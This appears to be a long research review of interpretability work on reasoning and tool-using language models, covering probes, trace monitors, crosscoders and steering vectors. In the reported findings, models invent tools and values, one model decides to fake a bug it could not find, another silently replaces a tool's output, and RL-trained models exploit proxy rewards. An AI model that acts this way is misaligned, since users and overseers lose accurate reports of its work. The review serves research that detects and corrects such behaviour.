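Boppana and colleagues describe the 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter students as largely similar. That description fits the shape of the students' curves better than their averages. The averages span 9 points, though those of the two larger students differ by less than 2.

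The gap between R1 and the students may be partly due to differences in how the researchers trained the probes. For the students, they used a learning rate five times as high and half as many passes through the data, and they normalised the activations. In R1, changing only one such setting, the weight decay, which keeps a probe's weights small, lowered accuracy from 88.0% to 74.9%. That drop is nearly as large as the gap between R1 and its 32-billion-parameter student. In the two larger students, the probes failed at many layers, which the researchers suspect was due to unstable training. Better-tuned probes might detect the answer earlier in these models.

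Forced answering can't resolve this question because it worked less well in the distilled models. In the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, its accuracy fell in the second half of the trace, when the answer should have become clearer. Interrupting a distilled model mid-reasoning may put it in a situation unlike any in its training.

Still, the trend has a plausible explanation. A larger model has probably stored more of the facts that MMLU-Redux asks for, so it can have an answer before it begins to reason, while the 1.5-billion-parameter student has to reason its way to one.

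### Easy questions and hard ones

If stored knowledge explains the trend, R1 should behave more like a small distilled model when it cannot answer from memory. This is roughly what happened on GPQA Diamond, where all three methods started near chance and improved together as the reasoning went on.

To summarise the contrast, Boppana and colleagues divide each trace into twenty equal parts, measure how fast the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rises in each part, and average the difference between the two rates. The result is near zero if the two improve together, and large if the probe can read the answer from the start but the text reveals it only later, because the monitor then has much more room to improve.

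| Model and questions | Probe compared with monitor | Forced answer compared with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

R1's score fell from 0.417 on the easier questions to 0.012 on the harder ones, but GPT-OSS's fell by only about half. On GPQA Diamond, the researchers used the probes trained on MMLU-Redux without retraining them, and these were right 67.8% of the time in R1 and 50.7% in GPT-OSS. The weaker probe probably doesn't fully explain GPT-OSS's higher score, since forced answering gave a similar result without a probe. The monitor's instructions to return "N/A" when in doubt probably lowered its early accuracy, but they were the same for both sets of questions.

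The same questions are therefore a somewhat different test for a large model than for a small one. R1 may be able to answer a problem almost at once that takes an 8-billion-parameter student many steps, and their activations could differ for that reason alone. A fairer comparison would match questions by how often each model answers correctly without reasoning. Boppana and colleagues could not make that comparison with these two question sets, because GPQA Diamond was too hard for the small students.

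### Backtracking and changes in confidence

The same study tested whether backtracking in R1 accompanies real uncertainty. Gemini 2.5 Flash marked three kinds of turning point in the text: backtracking, sudden realizations, and reconsiderations. The researchers then separated the traces in which the probe gave one answer a probability of at least 90% throughout. Of R1's 522 MMLU-Redux traces, 215 met this condition.

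Turning points were about half as common in these high-confidence traces as in the rest, at 20 versus 45 per 1,000 steps. For backtracking alone, the rates were 1 and 3 per 1,000. The pattern was the same in GPT-OSS, with 53 turning points per 1,000 steps in high-confidence traces and 96 in the rest.

The abstract's claim that turning points occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief is too strong. R1's published rates imply that roughly one turning point in seven occurred in a trace where the probe's confidence never dropped below 90%. The high-confidence traces also probably come from easier questions, where a model has less to correct. The result shows that R1 backtracks more when its answer is less settled, but not that a change in confidence causes the backtracking.

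The timing results were inconsistent. The researchers counted a change of at least 20 percentage points in the leading answer's probability between two consecutive steps as a shift, then checked whether a turning point followed within ten steps. In R1 on MMLU-Redux, reconsiderations were about twice as common after a shift as in windows without one, but this relationship disappeared on GPQA Diamond. In GPT-OSS, turning points sometimes seemed to come before the shift, and the results depended on the chosen shift size and number of steps.

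Some individual traces show the expected sequence. On a question about Python 3, the probe's confidence in one answer rose to 90% while R1 reasoned as though the code were Python 2. The difference between the versions came up in the text at step 38, and the written answer and the probe's prediction both changed. But on the New World Order question, about the meaning of a historical term, R1 went through all four options three times while the probe stayed above 90% on the same answer.

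Ward and colleagues suggested that the direction behind backtracking in the 8-billion-parameter student might represent reasoning that is going badly. R1 backtracks more often in less confident traces, which is compatible with that idea but doesn't test it. Boppana and colleagues did not change any activations, and losing confidence in one of four answer letters is only one way for reasoning to go badly.

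### Separating size from training

R1 differs from its students in architecture, base model and training as well as size. The version of R1 that Boppana and colleagues used, R1-0528, is an update that DeepSeek released after the students. The 14.6-point gap in probe accuracy between R1 and the 32-billion-parameter student could come from any of these differences.

The students give a better test of size because they share their training data. Accuracy rose by 18 points from the smallest to the largest. But the two smaller students were built on a specialised mathematics base, which may have stored less of the history and law that MMLU-Redux covers. The study has no comparison that varies training while keeping size fixed. Running the protocol on the 32-billion-parameter student, QwQ-32B and Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, which share a base model, could provide one. Size would still need testing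 separately, because the share of the gap that Venhoff and colleagues' hybrids recovered on MATH-500 also varied with size among models trained by reinforcement learning alone.

A comparison of refusals has the same problem. Yamaguchi and colleagues looked for the point in a model's reasoning where it settles on refusing a harmful request. They selected requests that a model sometimes refused and sometimes answered, depending on the reasoning it wrote. They cut the reasoning after each sentence, had the model finish it ten times from each cut, and measured how much the outcomes still varied.

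In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the first sentence of the reasoning often determined whether the model refused or complied. When its reasoning about one request began with "someone is asking me how to commit identity theft", it refused in all 15 continuations, but when it began with "I'm trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft", it complied almost every time. These openings had much the same effect on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1, perhaps because both models learned such associations from R1. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome was settled more gradually as the reasoning went on.

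Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that imitation may teach a student model the form of deliberation without its full function, and warn that findings about distilled models may not transfer. They acknowledge that GPT-OSS-20B is larger, so they can't attribute the difference to training alone. Its deliberative alignment could also make its decisions more gradual at any size. The resampling experiment used only the models' text and final outcomes, so it cannot show whether their activations differ correspondingly.

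### Other studies inside very large models

Goodfire, an interpretability company that employs most of the *Reasoning Theater* team, had earlier tried to change R1's behaviour. Its *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* (2025) describes Hazra and colleagues' two sparse autoencoders for R1, one trained on general reasoning and one on mathematics. Some of the autoencoders' features correspond to backtracking, so the same method finds such features in both the students and R1.

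Strengthening a feature for division could change how R1 handled "What is 1024 times 2?", but only if the researchers waited to steer until R1 had written an opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". More than 95% of R1's English traces begin with "Okay,", and Goodfire hypothesises that R1 treats this opening as part of the prompt. When the researchers steered too strongly with some features, R1 unexpectedly returned to its normal behaviour before its text became incoherent.

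Goodfire had not seen either effect in models without reasoning training, but had not investigated this systematically. It isn't clear that model size causes either effect. The students learned from R1's writing, so their traces quoted by Yamaguchi and colleagues also begin with "Okay, so". Steering the students from the first token might fail for the same reason.

Anthropic has studied its own, closed models in a different way. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) introduced in July, presents a tool called the Jacobian lens. For each layer $\ell$ the researchers computed

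$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \geq t$$

This matrix describes how a small change to the activation $h_{\ell,t}$ affects the final-layer activations for the same token and later ones, averaged over 1,000 prompts. It can be combined with the model's output matrix to turn any activation into a list of words the activation makes the model more likely to write, now or later.

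One test used questions with an unwritten intermediate step. For "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens gave "spider" in the middle layers, though the model never wrote the word. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Over 50 such prompts, these swaps produced the intended answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The procedure therefore carries over between these models, whose parameter counts Anthropic has not published. But this test concerns reasoning within the network's layers, while most of the studies of the student models concern what a model does over a long written trace.

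The same paper applies the lens to traces with tools. While Opus 4.5 was reading fabricated search results, the lens gave "fake" and "injection". When Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in a coding session and decided to invent one, the lens gave "panic". In another case, the model silently replaced a tool's incorrect output with the correct value. These case studies show that the lens can give readable words in an agent's trace, but individual transcripts can't show how reliably it does so or whether tool outputs change its accuracy.

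| Study | Very large models | Reasoning examined | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boppana and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS 120B | When the answer becomes readable; backtracking and other turning points | None reported |
| Goodfire | DeepSeek-R1 | Features for backtracking and for answering quickly | None reported |
| Vitenko | Qwen3-235B-A22B | Expressions of doubt | None reported |
| *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* | Claude models, sizes unpublished | Unwritten intermediate steps and planning | Individual case studies |

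### What it costs to store the activations

Cost is one reason why there are few such studies. A model's activations for one token take up the number of layers times the width of each vector times the bytes per number. At two bytes, the 1.5-billion-parameter student needs

$$28 \times 1{,}536 \times 2 = 86{,}016 \text{ bytes} \approx 0.09 \text{ MB}$$

and R1 needs

$$61 \times 7{,}168 \times 2 = 874{,}496 \text{ bytes} \approx 0.87 \text{ MB}$$

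R1 has about 450 times as many parameters, but its activations take only about ten times as much space, so running the model is a greater obstacle than storing its activations. For researchers who can't run R1, Goodfire's *DeepSeek R1 SAE l37* supplies databases of the passages where each feature is most active. With these, they can interpret the features but can't test new prompts or steer the model.

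Activations from long traces still take a lot of storage. Boppana and colleagues collected activations from every layer at every token, and allowed R1 up to 30,000 tokens per response. One response of that length would take 26 gigabytes, and a thousand would take 26 terabytes. An agent's run of 200,000 tokens would take about 175 gigabytes.

Keeping a single layer reduces R1's storage total by a factor of 61, but the researcher first has to find out which layer to keep. Averaging activations over each step, as Nikankin and colleagues did, also saves space but removes the differences between tokens within a step. An attention probe like the one that worked in R1 needs those differences because it weights tokens separately.

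## What reinforcement learning on tool calls changes inside a model

The before-and-after comparisons described so far used models trained by reinforcement learning to answer questions in text. In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026) instead compared Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter base model, with a version that ToolRL, a reinforcement learning procedure, had trained to call tools. They report that strengthening one feature can bring out most of the trained model's tool calling. This is the most direct evidence so far on what tool training changes, but it has serious weaknesses.

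### A dictionary in three parts

Baek and Tegmark sorted their crosscoders' features into shared and model-specific ones after training. Shportko and colleagues also used a variant, the dedicated feature crosscoder, that fixes the sorting in advance. It divides the dictionary into features for the tool-trained model ($T$), features for the base model ($B$) and shared features ($S$):

$$\hat{a}^{\text{tool}} = \sum_{k \in T \cup S} f_k\, d_k^{\text{tool}}, \qquad \hat{a}^{\text{base}} = \sum_{k \in B \cup S} f_k\, d_k^{\text{base}}$$

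In one version, each model has 819 of the 8,192 features to itself, and the two models share the other 6,554. If tool training added something the base model lacks, it should end up mostly in $T$.

The researchers trained 48 crosscoders, 36 with features reserved for each model and 12 without. They varied the dictionary size, how many features could be active at once, the share of features reserved for each model, and whether training penalised the reserved features. Half of the training samples were general web text, and half were ToolRL's instructions with their outputs.

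The models were tested on 100 prompts that list available tools, with responses of up to 200 tokens. The main measure, tool correctness, checks whether the tool name in the model's call roughly matches any name in the list. It doesn't check whether that tool suits the request or the arguments are right.

### Steering with one feature

To choose features for steering, the researchers ranked them by how much more active they were on tool-use text than on general text. They then strengthened feature $i$ in the tool-trained model:

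$$h' = h + (\alpha - 1)\, f_i\, d_i$$

Strengthening the top-ranked feature at layer 13 to 32 times its usual contribution ($\alpha = 32$) raised tool correctness by 65 percentage points (95% interval: 48 to 82). The test had only 40 prompts, and these figures are consistent with 27 prompts changing from failure to success and one changing from success to failure.

| Features strengthened | Number | Gain in points | 95% interval |
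|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved for the tool-trained model | 1 | 65.0 | 47.9 to 82.1 |
| Shared | 1 | 32.5 | 7.0 to 58.0 |
| Shared | 38 | 62.5 | 43.8 to 81.2 |
| Ordinary crosscoder | 1 | 47.5 | 27.0 to 68.0 |
| Ordinary crosscoder | 33 | 70.0 | 53.5 to 86.5 |

Each row gives the best result over several steering strengths, which inflates the gains. Shportko and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't retest the best results on new prompts. One feature was enough for a gain of at least 35 points at seven of the nine layers they tried, so the effect doesn't depend on layer 13. But they report no comparison with randomly chosen features from the same group. Features reserved for the base model had no effect, which was guaranteed because the crosscoder gives them no direction in the tool-trained model.

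The steered feature responds to the template of a tool call, such as the markers that open a call or a response and the standard text around parameters. Shportko and colleagues describe the strongest features in general as template detectors rather than broad concepts of tool use. Their selection method favours such features because it keeps only those active on at least 30% of tool-use text and at most 10% of general text, and the template appears throughout tool-use text but hardly ever in general text. A feature that represents a need for missing information might be active too often in general text to pass this filter.

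Tool choice and formatting also changed separately in the base model. When the researchers replaced its activations with the crosscoders' reconstructions, its tool correctness rose from 0% to an average of 6.8%, but it never produced a correctly formatted call. They interpret this as a sign that shared features partly determine which tool the model chooses, while the template depends on narrower features. That seems reasonable, though 6.8% is a small effect. If they are right, the feature with the largest steering effect may be of little use in an agent that writes its calls in another format.

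### A suspiciously low starting score

Before any intervention, the tool-trained model named a listed tool on only 19% of the prompts. When the researchers replaced its activations with crosscoder reconstructions, the average rose to 50.1%. All 48 crosscoders improved the score, by between 7 and 64 points, even though a reconstruction is only approximate and would normally be expected to make a model somewhat worse. The best one raised the score to 83% without any steering, a gain almost as large as the one from the single feature.

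Shportko and colleagues suggest that keeping only the most active features removes noise. If so, one might expect the gain to vary with reconstruction error, but the two were barely correlated. The crosscoders learned half their features from ToolRL examples, so another possibility is that they push activations toward what is typical of text with tool calls.

Either way, 19% probably understates what this model can do. *ToolRL* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025) reports that its 3-billion-parameter model scored 53.0% overall on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a broad test of tool use. The two tests differ, but naming any tool on a list should be easier than most BFCL tasks.

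A published example suggests one reason for the low score. The prompt, as the researchers describe it, lists seven functions for handling lists and strings but contains no user request. The unsteered model asks what the user wants, which counts as a failure. The steered model makes up a request to split a list of five numbers into chunks and calls the list-splitting function, which counts as a success. Asking was the better response, although the researchers describe the steered model as inferring a plausible goal. If many of the prompts had no request, much of the 65-point gain reflects a greater tendency to call tools without a reason. The 200-token limit may also have cut off some responses before the call.

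The baseline for the 65-point gain is also unclear. A gain that large requires a starting score of at most 35%, but in the main comparison the model scored 57% with the same crosscoder's reconstruction alone. The baseline may have been the model without reconstruction, since the steering formula adds the feature to the original activations, but the published example compares two runs that both use the reconstruction. The lower starting score could also come from the smaller set of prompts.

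A separate problem is that Shportko and colleagues compared the tool-trained model with the base version of Qwen2.5-3B, whereas Qian and colleagues had trained it from the instruction-tuned version. Features that appear only in the tool-trained model may therefore come from instruction tuning. This is plausible because *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) reports that instruction tuning increased the number of tool-specific features at one layer of a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model, though not in a 4-billion-parameter one. A crosscoder trained on all three Qwen models, like the three-model version that Shi and colleagues used for text-only training, could separate the effects of instruction tuning from those of reinforcement learning.

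The researchers say they measured the tendency to write correct tool calls under one fixed prompt and did not look for the prompt that would bring out the base model's best performance. I read the study as showing that a few features can make this model start a tool call, not that reinforcement learning put its ability to use tools into one feature.

### What ToolRL rewards

ToolRL has the model write its reasoning and a tool call, then compares the call with a reference call from the training data. The reward is

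$$R = R_{\text{format}} + \left(6 \cdot \frac{r_{\text{name}} + r_{\text{param}} + r_{\text{value}}}{S_{\max}} - 3\right)$$

$R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the required markers appear in the right order and 0 otherwise. The other terms measure how well the tool names, parameter names and parameter values match the reference, and $S_{\max}$ is the highest possible total. If the reference is one call with two parameters, $S_{\max} = 4$. A model that picks the right tool and parameters but gets one value wrong scores 3 out of 4, which gives 1.5 for correctness. With the point for format, its reward is 2.5 out of a maximum of 4.

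ToolRL's reward depends on whether the model writes the expected call, not on what the call returns or whether the task succeeds. Qian and colleagues also split multi-step conversations into single steps and put the earlier history in the prompt. ToolRL is therefore still reinforcement learning, but not outcome-based training over several turns. It partly resembles imitation because each step has a reference answer, although the model can reason freely before the call. Shportko and colleagues describe ToolRL as learning from execution feedback, which doesn't match this reward.

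By contrast, *Beyond Outcome Reward* (2025) says the search agents Search-R1, DeepResearcher and R1-Searcher were trained end to end with a reward for the outcome. Such an agent has to learn from the final result which searches were worth making.

The ToolRL model's gains extend beyond single-step tasks. With a web search tool, the 3-billion-parameter version answered 60% of the questions in Bamboogle, which require combining several facts, up from 52% before training. But it solved only 3.75% of BFCL's multi-turn tasks, up from 1%, so its crosscoder features come from a model that still fails most of them.

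### When reward labels measure completeness

In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) compared activations from successful and failed attempts at text-only reasoning and found that the difference largely reflects solution completeness. Researchers who study outcome-trained agents could easily make the same comparison, because every attempt comes with a reward, but they would risk mistaking completeness for good reasoning.

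They took attempts from a public collection of GRPO outputs, with rewards from −1 to 3. After removing incoherent text, they labelled 1,000 attempts with a reward of at least 2 as good and 1,000 with a reward of at most 0.5 as bad. They then trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features on Llama-3.1-8B's layer-22 activations for these attempts.

The researchers used the silhouette score to measure how well the features separated the groups. It is close to 1 if examples are much nearer to their own group than to the other, and close to 0 if the groups overlap. The score was 0.005 with all features, and rose to 0.79 when the researchers kept only the features that individually distinguished the groups and projected them onto a map. Without further checks, this result could be mistaken for the discovery of a small set of reasoning features.

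The next test was whether simpler information could separate the groups equally well. The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a classifier ranks a random good attempt above a random bad one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Information given to the classifier | AUC |
|---|---|
| Words and short phrases in the text | 0.84 |
| The same, without digits | 0.85 |
| The same, without words that mark an answer or the structure | 0.83 |
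| Length, whether the reasoning section is closed, and whether there is a boxed answer | 0.70 |
| Length only | 0.60 |

The word-based classifier scored 0.75 on held-out attempts. Of the good attempts, 99% contained a boxed answer, compared with 69% of the bad ones. All of the good attempts closed the reasoning section, compared with 83% of the bad ones. The good attempts were also longer, with a median of 1,211 words against 453. A feature that detects a finished solution would therefore look like a feature for good reasoning.

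Nagilla and colleagues also tried an existing sparse autoencoder that had been trained on ordinary text for the same model. None of its features passed their threshold for distinguishing the groups, and even the 50 that differed most gave a silhouette score of only 0.02. They conclude that the 0.79 score comes from fitting and selecting features on the same 2,000 attempts. They did not train an autoencoder on unfiltered attempts of the same kind, so they cannot tell whether filtering by reward made any difference.

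I find the warning convincing, but the results don't quite show that completeness explains most of the separation. The structural cues reach 0.70 ± 0.20, and the word-based classifier does almost as well without the words that mark an answer. Something else in the vocabulary must also distinguish the groups. It could be the subject or difficulty of the problem, since easy problems produce more high-reward attempts than hard ones.

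These problems probably get worse with agents, because a failed run may have run out of turns or never submitted a result, while a successful one usually ends with a completed task. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) addresses several of these problems. It cuts each run after the same number of turns, from 1 to 10, and trains linear probes on the activation at the last token the agent wrote. It keeps runs of the same task together, so that no probe is tested on a task it was trained on. It also compares runs within a task, and compares the probes with a baseline that uses only length and the number of turns. Without such controls, a study that sorts an agent's activations by reward may mostly measure how hard each task was or how far the agent got.

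### Better agents that invent more tools

Tool training can also produce behaviour that doesn't occur in a mathematics trace. *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha et al., 2025) tests whether models make up tools. Each request in its benchmark requires a particular tool, but the prompt provides either no tool or only an irrelevant one, so the model should say it can't fulfil the request. After reinforcement learning on tool tasks, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved from 13.6% to 23.5% on BFCL's multi-turn tasks, but the rate at which it made up tools when none was available rose from 34.8% to 90.2%. The same training without the reasoning step raised that rate only to 41.4%.

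Lu, Chaudhury and colleagues (2026) observed a milder version of this in some agents based on Qwen3-8B in *StateAlign*. Other groups trained LoopTool and AWM with reinforcement learning. The ToolRL row is Lu and colleagues' own run of that method, and the "outcome rewards" row comes from their own training data. StateAlign adds a signal that compares each response under two versions of the situation, such as with and without a phone number from the user.

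| Version of Qwen3-8B | BFCL multi-turn accuracy | Made-up tool use, no tool available | Made-up tool use, irrelevant tool only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 45.5% | 59.8% | 28.2% |
| ToolRL | 48.9% | 58.7% | 31.1% |
| AWM | 46.6% | 65.9% | 28.2% |
| LoopTool | 53.1% | 64.3% | 28.4% |
| Outcome rewards | 53.0% | 62.2% | 30.3% |
| StateAlign | 55.2% | 56.1% | 25.0% |

Training with outcome rewards alone also raised the rate of invented calls when no tool was available, by 4.8 points in the 4-billion-parameter model and 3.0 points in the 14-billion-parameter model, while multi-turn accuracy rose by about 7 points in both. StateAlign lowered the rate of invented calls at all three model sizes, so better performance doesn't have to come with more of them.

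The rates depend heavily on how each group ran the test. Yin and colleagues report about 5% for Qwen3-8B with no tool available, whether or not the model reasons first, while Lu and colleagues report 59.8% for the same model on the same benchmark. Comparisons within each paper are therefore more informative than the rates themselves.

Lu and colleagues also found that a model's actions don't always follow its reasoning. When a required value was missing, 95% of Qwen3-8B's responses noted this in the reasoning, but only 65% asked the user for it. In one case, the reasoning ended with a decision to ask for the user's phone number, but the model then called the tool with a made-up number. When the reasoning proposed asking or doing something else first, 17.4% of responses made the call anyway. ToolRL hardly changed this figure (16.4%), while LoopTool reduced it to 5.8%.

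Lu and colleagues measured only behaviour. Probes could show whether the activations still represent the value as missing when the model writes the call. If they do, the problem lies in how the model uses that information, and a monitor could catch the problem. Text-only reasoning studies have no equivalent case, because nothing in the trace depends on whether the model asks for information or acts.

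Yin and colleagues did examine activations, but in a model trained by reinforcement learning on school mathematics. That model also made up more tools after training. They compared it with its starting model using centered kernel alignment, which measures how closely two models agree on which inputs are similar, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score stayed above 0.9 at every layer for mathematics problems but fell below 0.75 in the early and middle layers for requests that need tools. Training on text alone can therefore change activations more for tool requests than for the kind of problem used in training. The comparison included only these two kinds of input, so it is unclear whether the larger change is specific to tool requests or would occur with any unfamiliar request.

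They also trained linear classifiers to tell correct responses from made-up tool use in the same model. The best ones, in the later layers of the residual stream, were right a little over 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is a weak signal, and the published formula calculates accuracy on the same examples used to train the classifier.

### Search and code agents trained on outcomes

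A few activation studies examine agents closer to those in use. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (2025) studies search models trained with outcome-based reinforcement learning. It identifies linear directions that control how safe the models' search queries are, and finds that training gradually moves the queries toward the harmful end. Penalising movement along these directions during training restored safety to the level of the instruction-tuned model while preserving question-answering accuracy. This is good evidence that linear methods can work in tool-using models trained on outcomes, but it concerns the safety of queries, not how the models reason about what they find.

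*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) tracks concept vectors through checkpoints of a reinforcement learning run on programming tasks. The vectors represent whether a solution is correct, whether it will earn the reward, and whether the model is reasoning about an exploit. Every checkpoint reads the same solutions, including some that earn the training reward but fail a stricter evaluation. This avoids part of the problem Nagilla and colleagues identified, because changes in the activations can't come from changes in the text. But in this test the models read submitted solutions and don't work through a task with tools.

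*Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) uses full agent runs, in which a model edits code and runs tests over dozens of steps. Linear probes on the activations detected whether the current program was correct well above chance, and could predict the outcome of some edits up to about 25 steps ahead. This supports the view that probing methods transfer to long runs with tools, but the study did not examine what reinforcement learning changed.

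Other studies of outcome-trained agents rely on text. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses sparse autoencoder features, but they come from a separate model that reads the agents' traces. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) measures the base model's perplexity on a search agent's successful traces, which is higher when the base model gives the text a lower probability. The median was 2.79 for reasoning and 1.94 for search queries. The paper concludes that reinforcement learning mainly changed how the agent uses what it finds, rather than what it searches for. However, search queries may just be more predictable than reasoning, and ruling this out would require the same two figures for the base model's own traces.

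As of October 2026, no published study appears to have traced backtracking or uncertainty in the activations of a search or code agent before and after outcome-based training. These are the behaviours studied most in the models distilled from R1.

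## Whether directions found in short prompts still work in multi-turn tool use

A developer who gives tools to an existing model changes its context but not its weights. The prompt now lists tools and specifies a format for calling them, and the conversation grows with every call. A direction found in short prompts might work as before, stop working, or need a different strength to work. In the last case, a test at the old strength would be misleading.

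All of these are questions about vector transfer within one model, so the obstacles to moving a vector between models don't arise.

### The same direction at a different strength

A single-author preprint from July 2026 measured how the required strength changes, using refusal as the behaviour. The author computed a direction for refusal from chat prompts and tested it in two settings. One was an ordinary chat prompt. The other put the same request inside an agent prompt, which told the model to alternate between reasoning and tool calls and offered dummy tools that always return the same values. The author steered at a range of strengths on 200 requests in each setting, counted coherent refusals, and fitted an S-shaped curve to the results. One way to write such a curve is

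$$R(\alpha) = R_0 + \frac{R_{\max} - R_0}{1 + e^{-(\alpha - m)/w}}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the steering strength, $R_0$ and $R_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest refusal rates, and $w$ sets how gradually the rate rises. The midpoint $m$ is the strength that produces half the full effect. If the direction still works but needs a different strength, $m$ changes.

| Model | Half-effect strength in chat | Half-effect strength in the agent prompt | Change |
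|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.84 | 5.85 | +21% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.0 | 20.6 | −38% |

The direction increased refusals in both chat and agent settings, but the agent setting required more strength than chat in Llama and less in Qwen. In Llama, a strength of 4.84 gives half the effect in chat, but a developer who kept it for the agent would get less than half. In Qwen, the equivalent chat strength is 33.0, about 1.6 times what the agent needs, so the developer would get much more than half the effect and come closer to the strengths at which steering damages the text.

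The size of the difference depends on how steep the curves are. The next table combines midpoints from the experiment with illustrative assumptions that refusals rise from 0% to 100% in both settings and that $w = 1$ for Llama and $w = 5$ for Qwen.

| Model | Strength | Refusals in chat | Refusals in the agent | Agent divided by chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.00 | 14% | 5% | 0.40 |
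| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.84 | 50% | 27% | 0.53 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.00 | 96% | 90% | 0.93 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.6 | 8% | 50% | 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.0 | 50% | 92% | 1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.0 | 97% | 99.7% | 1.03 |

The ratio in the last column is a poor summary of transfer because it depends on the strength tested. In Llama, the vector appears to transfer almost intact at a strength of 8 but to lose more than half its effect at 3. A ratio at one strength also doesn't show whether the vector needs a higher strength to produce its full effect or can no longer produce it at any strength. A developer can fix only the first problem by turning up the strength.

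The real curves also differed somewhat in shape, which makes the ratio even less stable. In all five cases where the author could compute it, the ratio was above 1 at some strengths and below 1 at others, so the same vector looked stronger or weaker in the agent prompt depending on the strength used.

It is not clear why the midpoint moves. Differences in activation size alone don't explain it. Activations were 9% to 14% smaller in the agent prompt, so the same vector was a larger change relative to them and every model should have needed less steering strength, but Llama needed more. Before the test, the author also recorded a forecast that Gemma-3-12B would need more strength in the agent prompt, which turned out to be wrong.

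The evidence that the required strength can both rise and fall also depends heavily on Llama. In the other four cases with a clear shift, including a second Qwen2.5-7B experiment, the agent prompt needed less strength. Llama's increase of 1.01 has an interval of 0.78 to 1.27, but the interval just includes zero under a stricter rule that drops the highest strengths from the fit.

There are other reasons for caution about applying this to agents. The work's only author discloses that an automated research loop designed and ran most of the experiments. The models are ordinary chat models and the behaviour is refusal, so the results don't show that a backtracking vector would shift in the same way. The agent prompt is also short (188 tokens in one comparison, against 44 for the chat prompt), whereas a real agent's context can reach many thousands. The chat prompt also contained an instruction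 to comply that the agent prompt lacked, so the two settings differed in more than tools and format.

The reasoning behind the measurement doesn't depend on these details, and it also applies to Liu and Sreedhar's failed attempt to steer a distilled model at a fixed scale.

### A vector for calling tools, tested in long conversations

Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) studied a more demanding change of context in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* They looked for a direction that determines whether a model calls a tool or answers in text. Their main model was Qwen3-8B, a distilled model, with its reasoning mode switched off. In that mode, the first token of the response shows the decision because every tool call starts with a special marker.

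The researchers wrote pairs of single-turn coding prompts that differ in one word. When asked to "write" a function, the model called a file-writing tool, and when asked to "discuss" the same function, it answered in text. They averaged the difference in activations at layer 24 and the last prompt token over 300 such pairs. This gave them a difference-of-means vector from closely matched examples, which the backtracking studies did not have. On 200 further pairs, adding the vector turned every text answer into a tool call, and subtracting it turned every tool call into a text answer.

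They then used the same vector, at the same strength, in conversations from τ²-Bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles customer-service requests. The conversations contained between 5,385 and 15,690 tokens, with 16 to 43 available tools and a history of earlier calls. The researchers took 200 points where the model was about to call a tool and 200 where it was about to answer in text, and changed a single activation at each. (At one of the 200 intended calls, the unsteered model turned out not to call a tool.)

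| Intervention in Qwen3-8B | Short coding prompts | τ²-Bench conversations | Random vector of the same length, τ²-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the vector: calls suppressed | 100% | 36.7% | 1.5% |
| Add the vector: calls induced | 100% | 70.0% | 0.0% |

The results with random vectors show that not every disturbance of this size changes the decision. In a separate test on short prompts, a random vector induced calls 18.7% of the time, so the decisions in the long conversations were, if anything, harder to change with a random vector. The direction has a similar meaning in both contexts.

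The direction's effect was smaller in the long conversations, but part of the drop probably comes from how Gong and colleagues chose the short prompts. They kept only pairs in which changing one word changed the decision, so those decisions were easy to flip. The τ²-Bench decisions were not filtered this way, and many may have been clear-cut. For example, when an agent has just received a request for account details, the obvious next step is to look them up.

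The size of the drop also depends on the measure. Before choosing a token, a model gives each candidate a score, called a logit. Adding the vector raised the logit of the tool-call marker by an average of 7.39 in the short prompts and 19.42 in τ²-Bench, about 2.6 times as much, yet it flipped a smaller share of decisions in τ²-Bench. This is possible because the marker has to overtake the best competing token, and it may have started much further behind in τ²-Bench. Subtracting the vector lowered the logit by 7.48 in the short prompts and 5.55 in τ²-Bench, about three quarters as much.

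The τ²-Bench results have the same limitation as the refusal results. They come from one strength, so they cannot show whether subtraction could achieve more than 36.7% at a higher strength. Two other experiments by the same team suggest that strength matters. In one, the team applied the coding vector to single-turn prompts about web search, databases and email, rescaling it for each domain, and in Qwen3-8B it again flipped every decision. In the other, they tried two strengths on requests that imply a need for a tool without an explicit instruction. In IBM's Granite-3.3-8B, subtracting the vector suppressed 35.5% of calls at its original strength and 88.5% at 1.5 times that strength. A random vector at the higher strength suppressed 27.5%.

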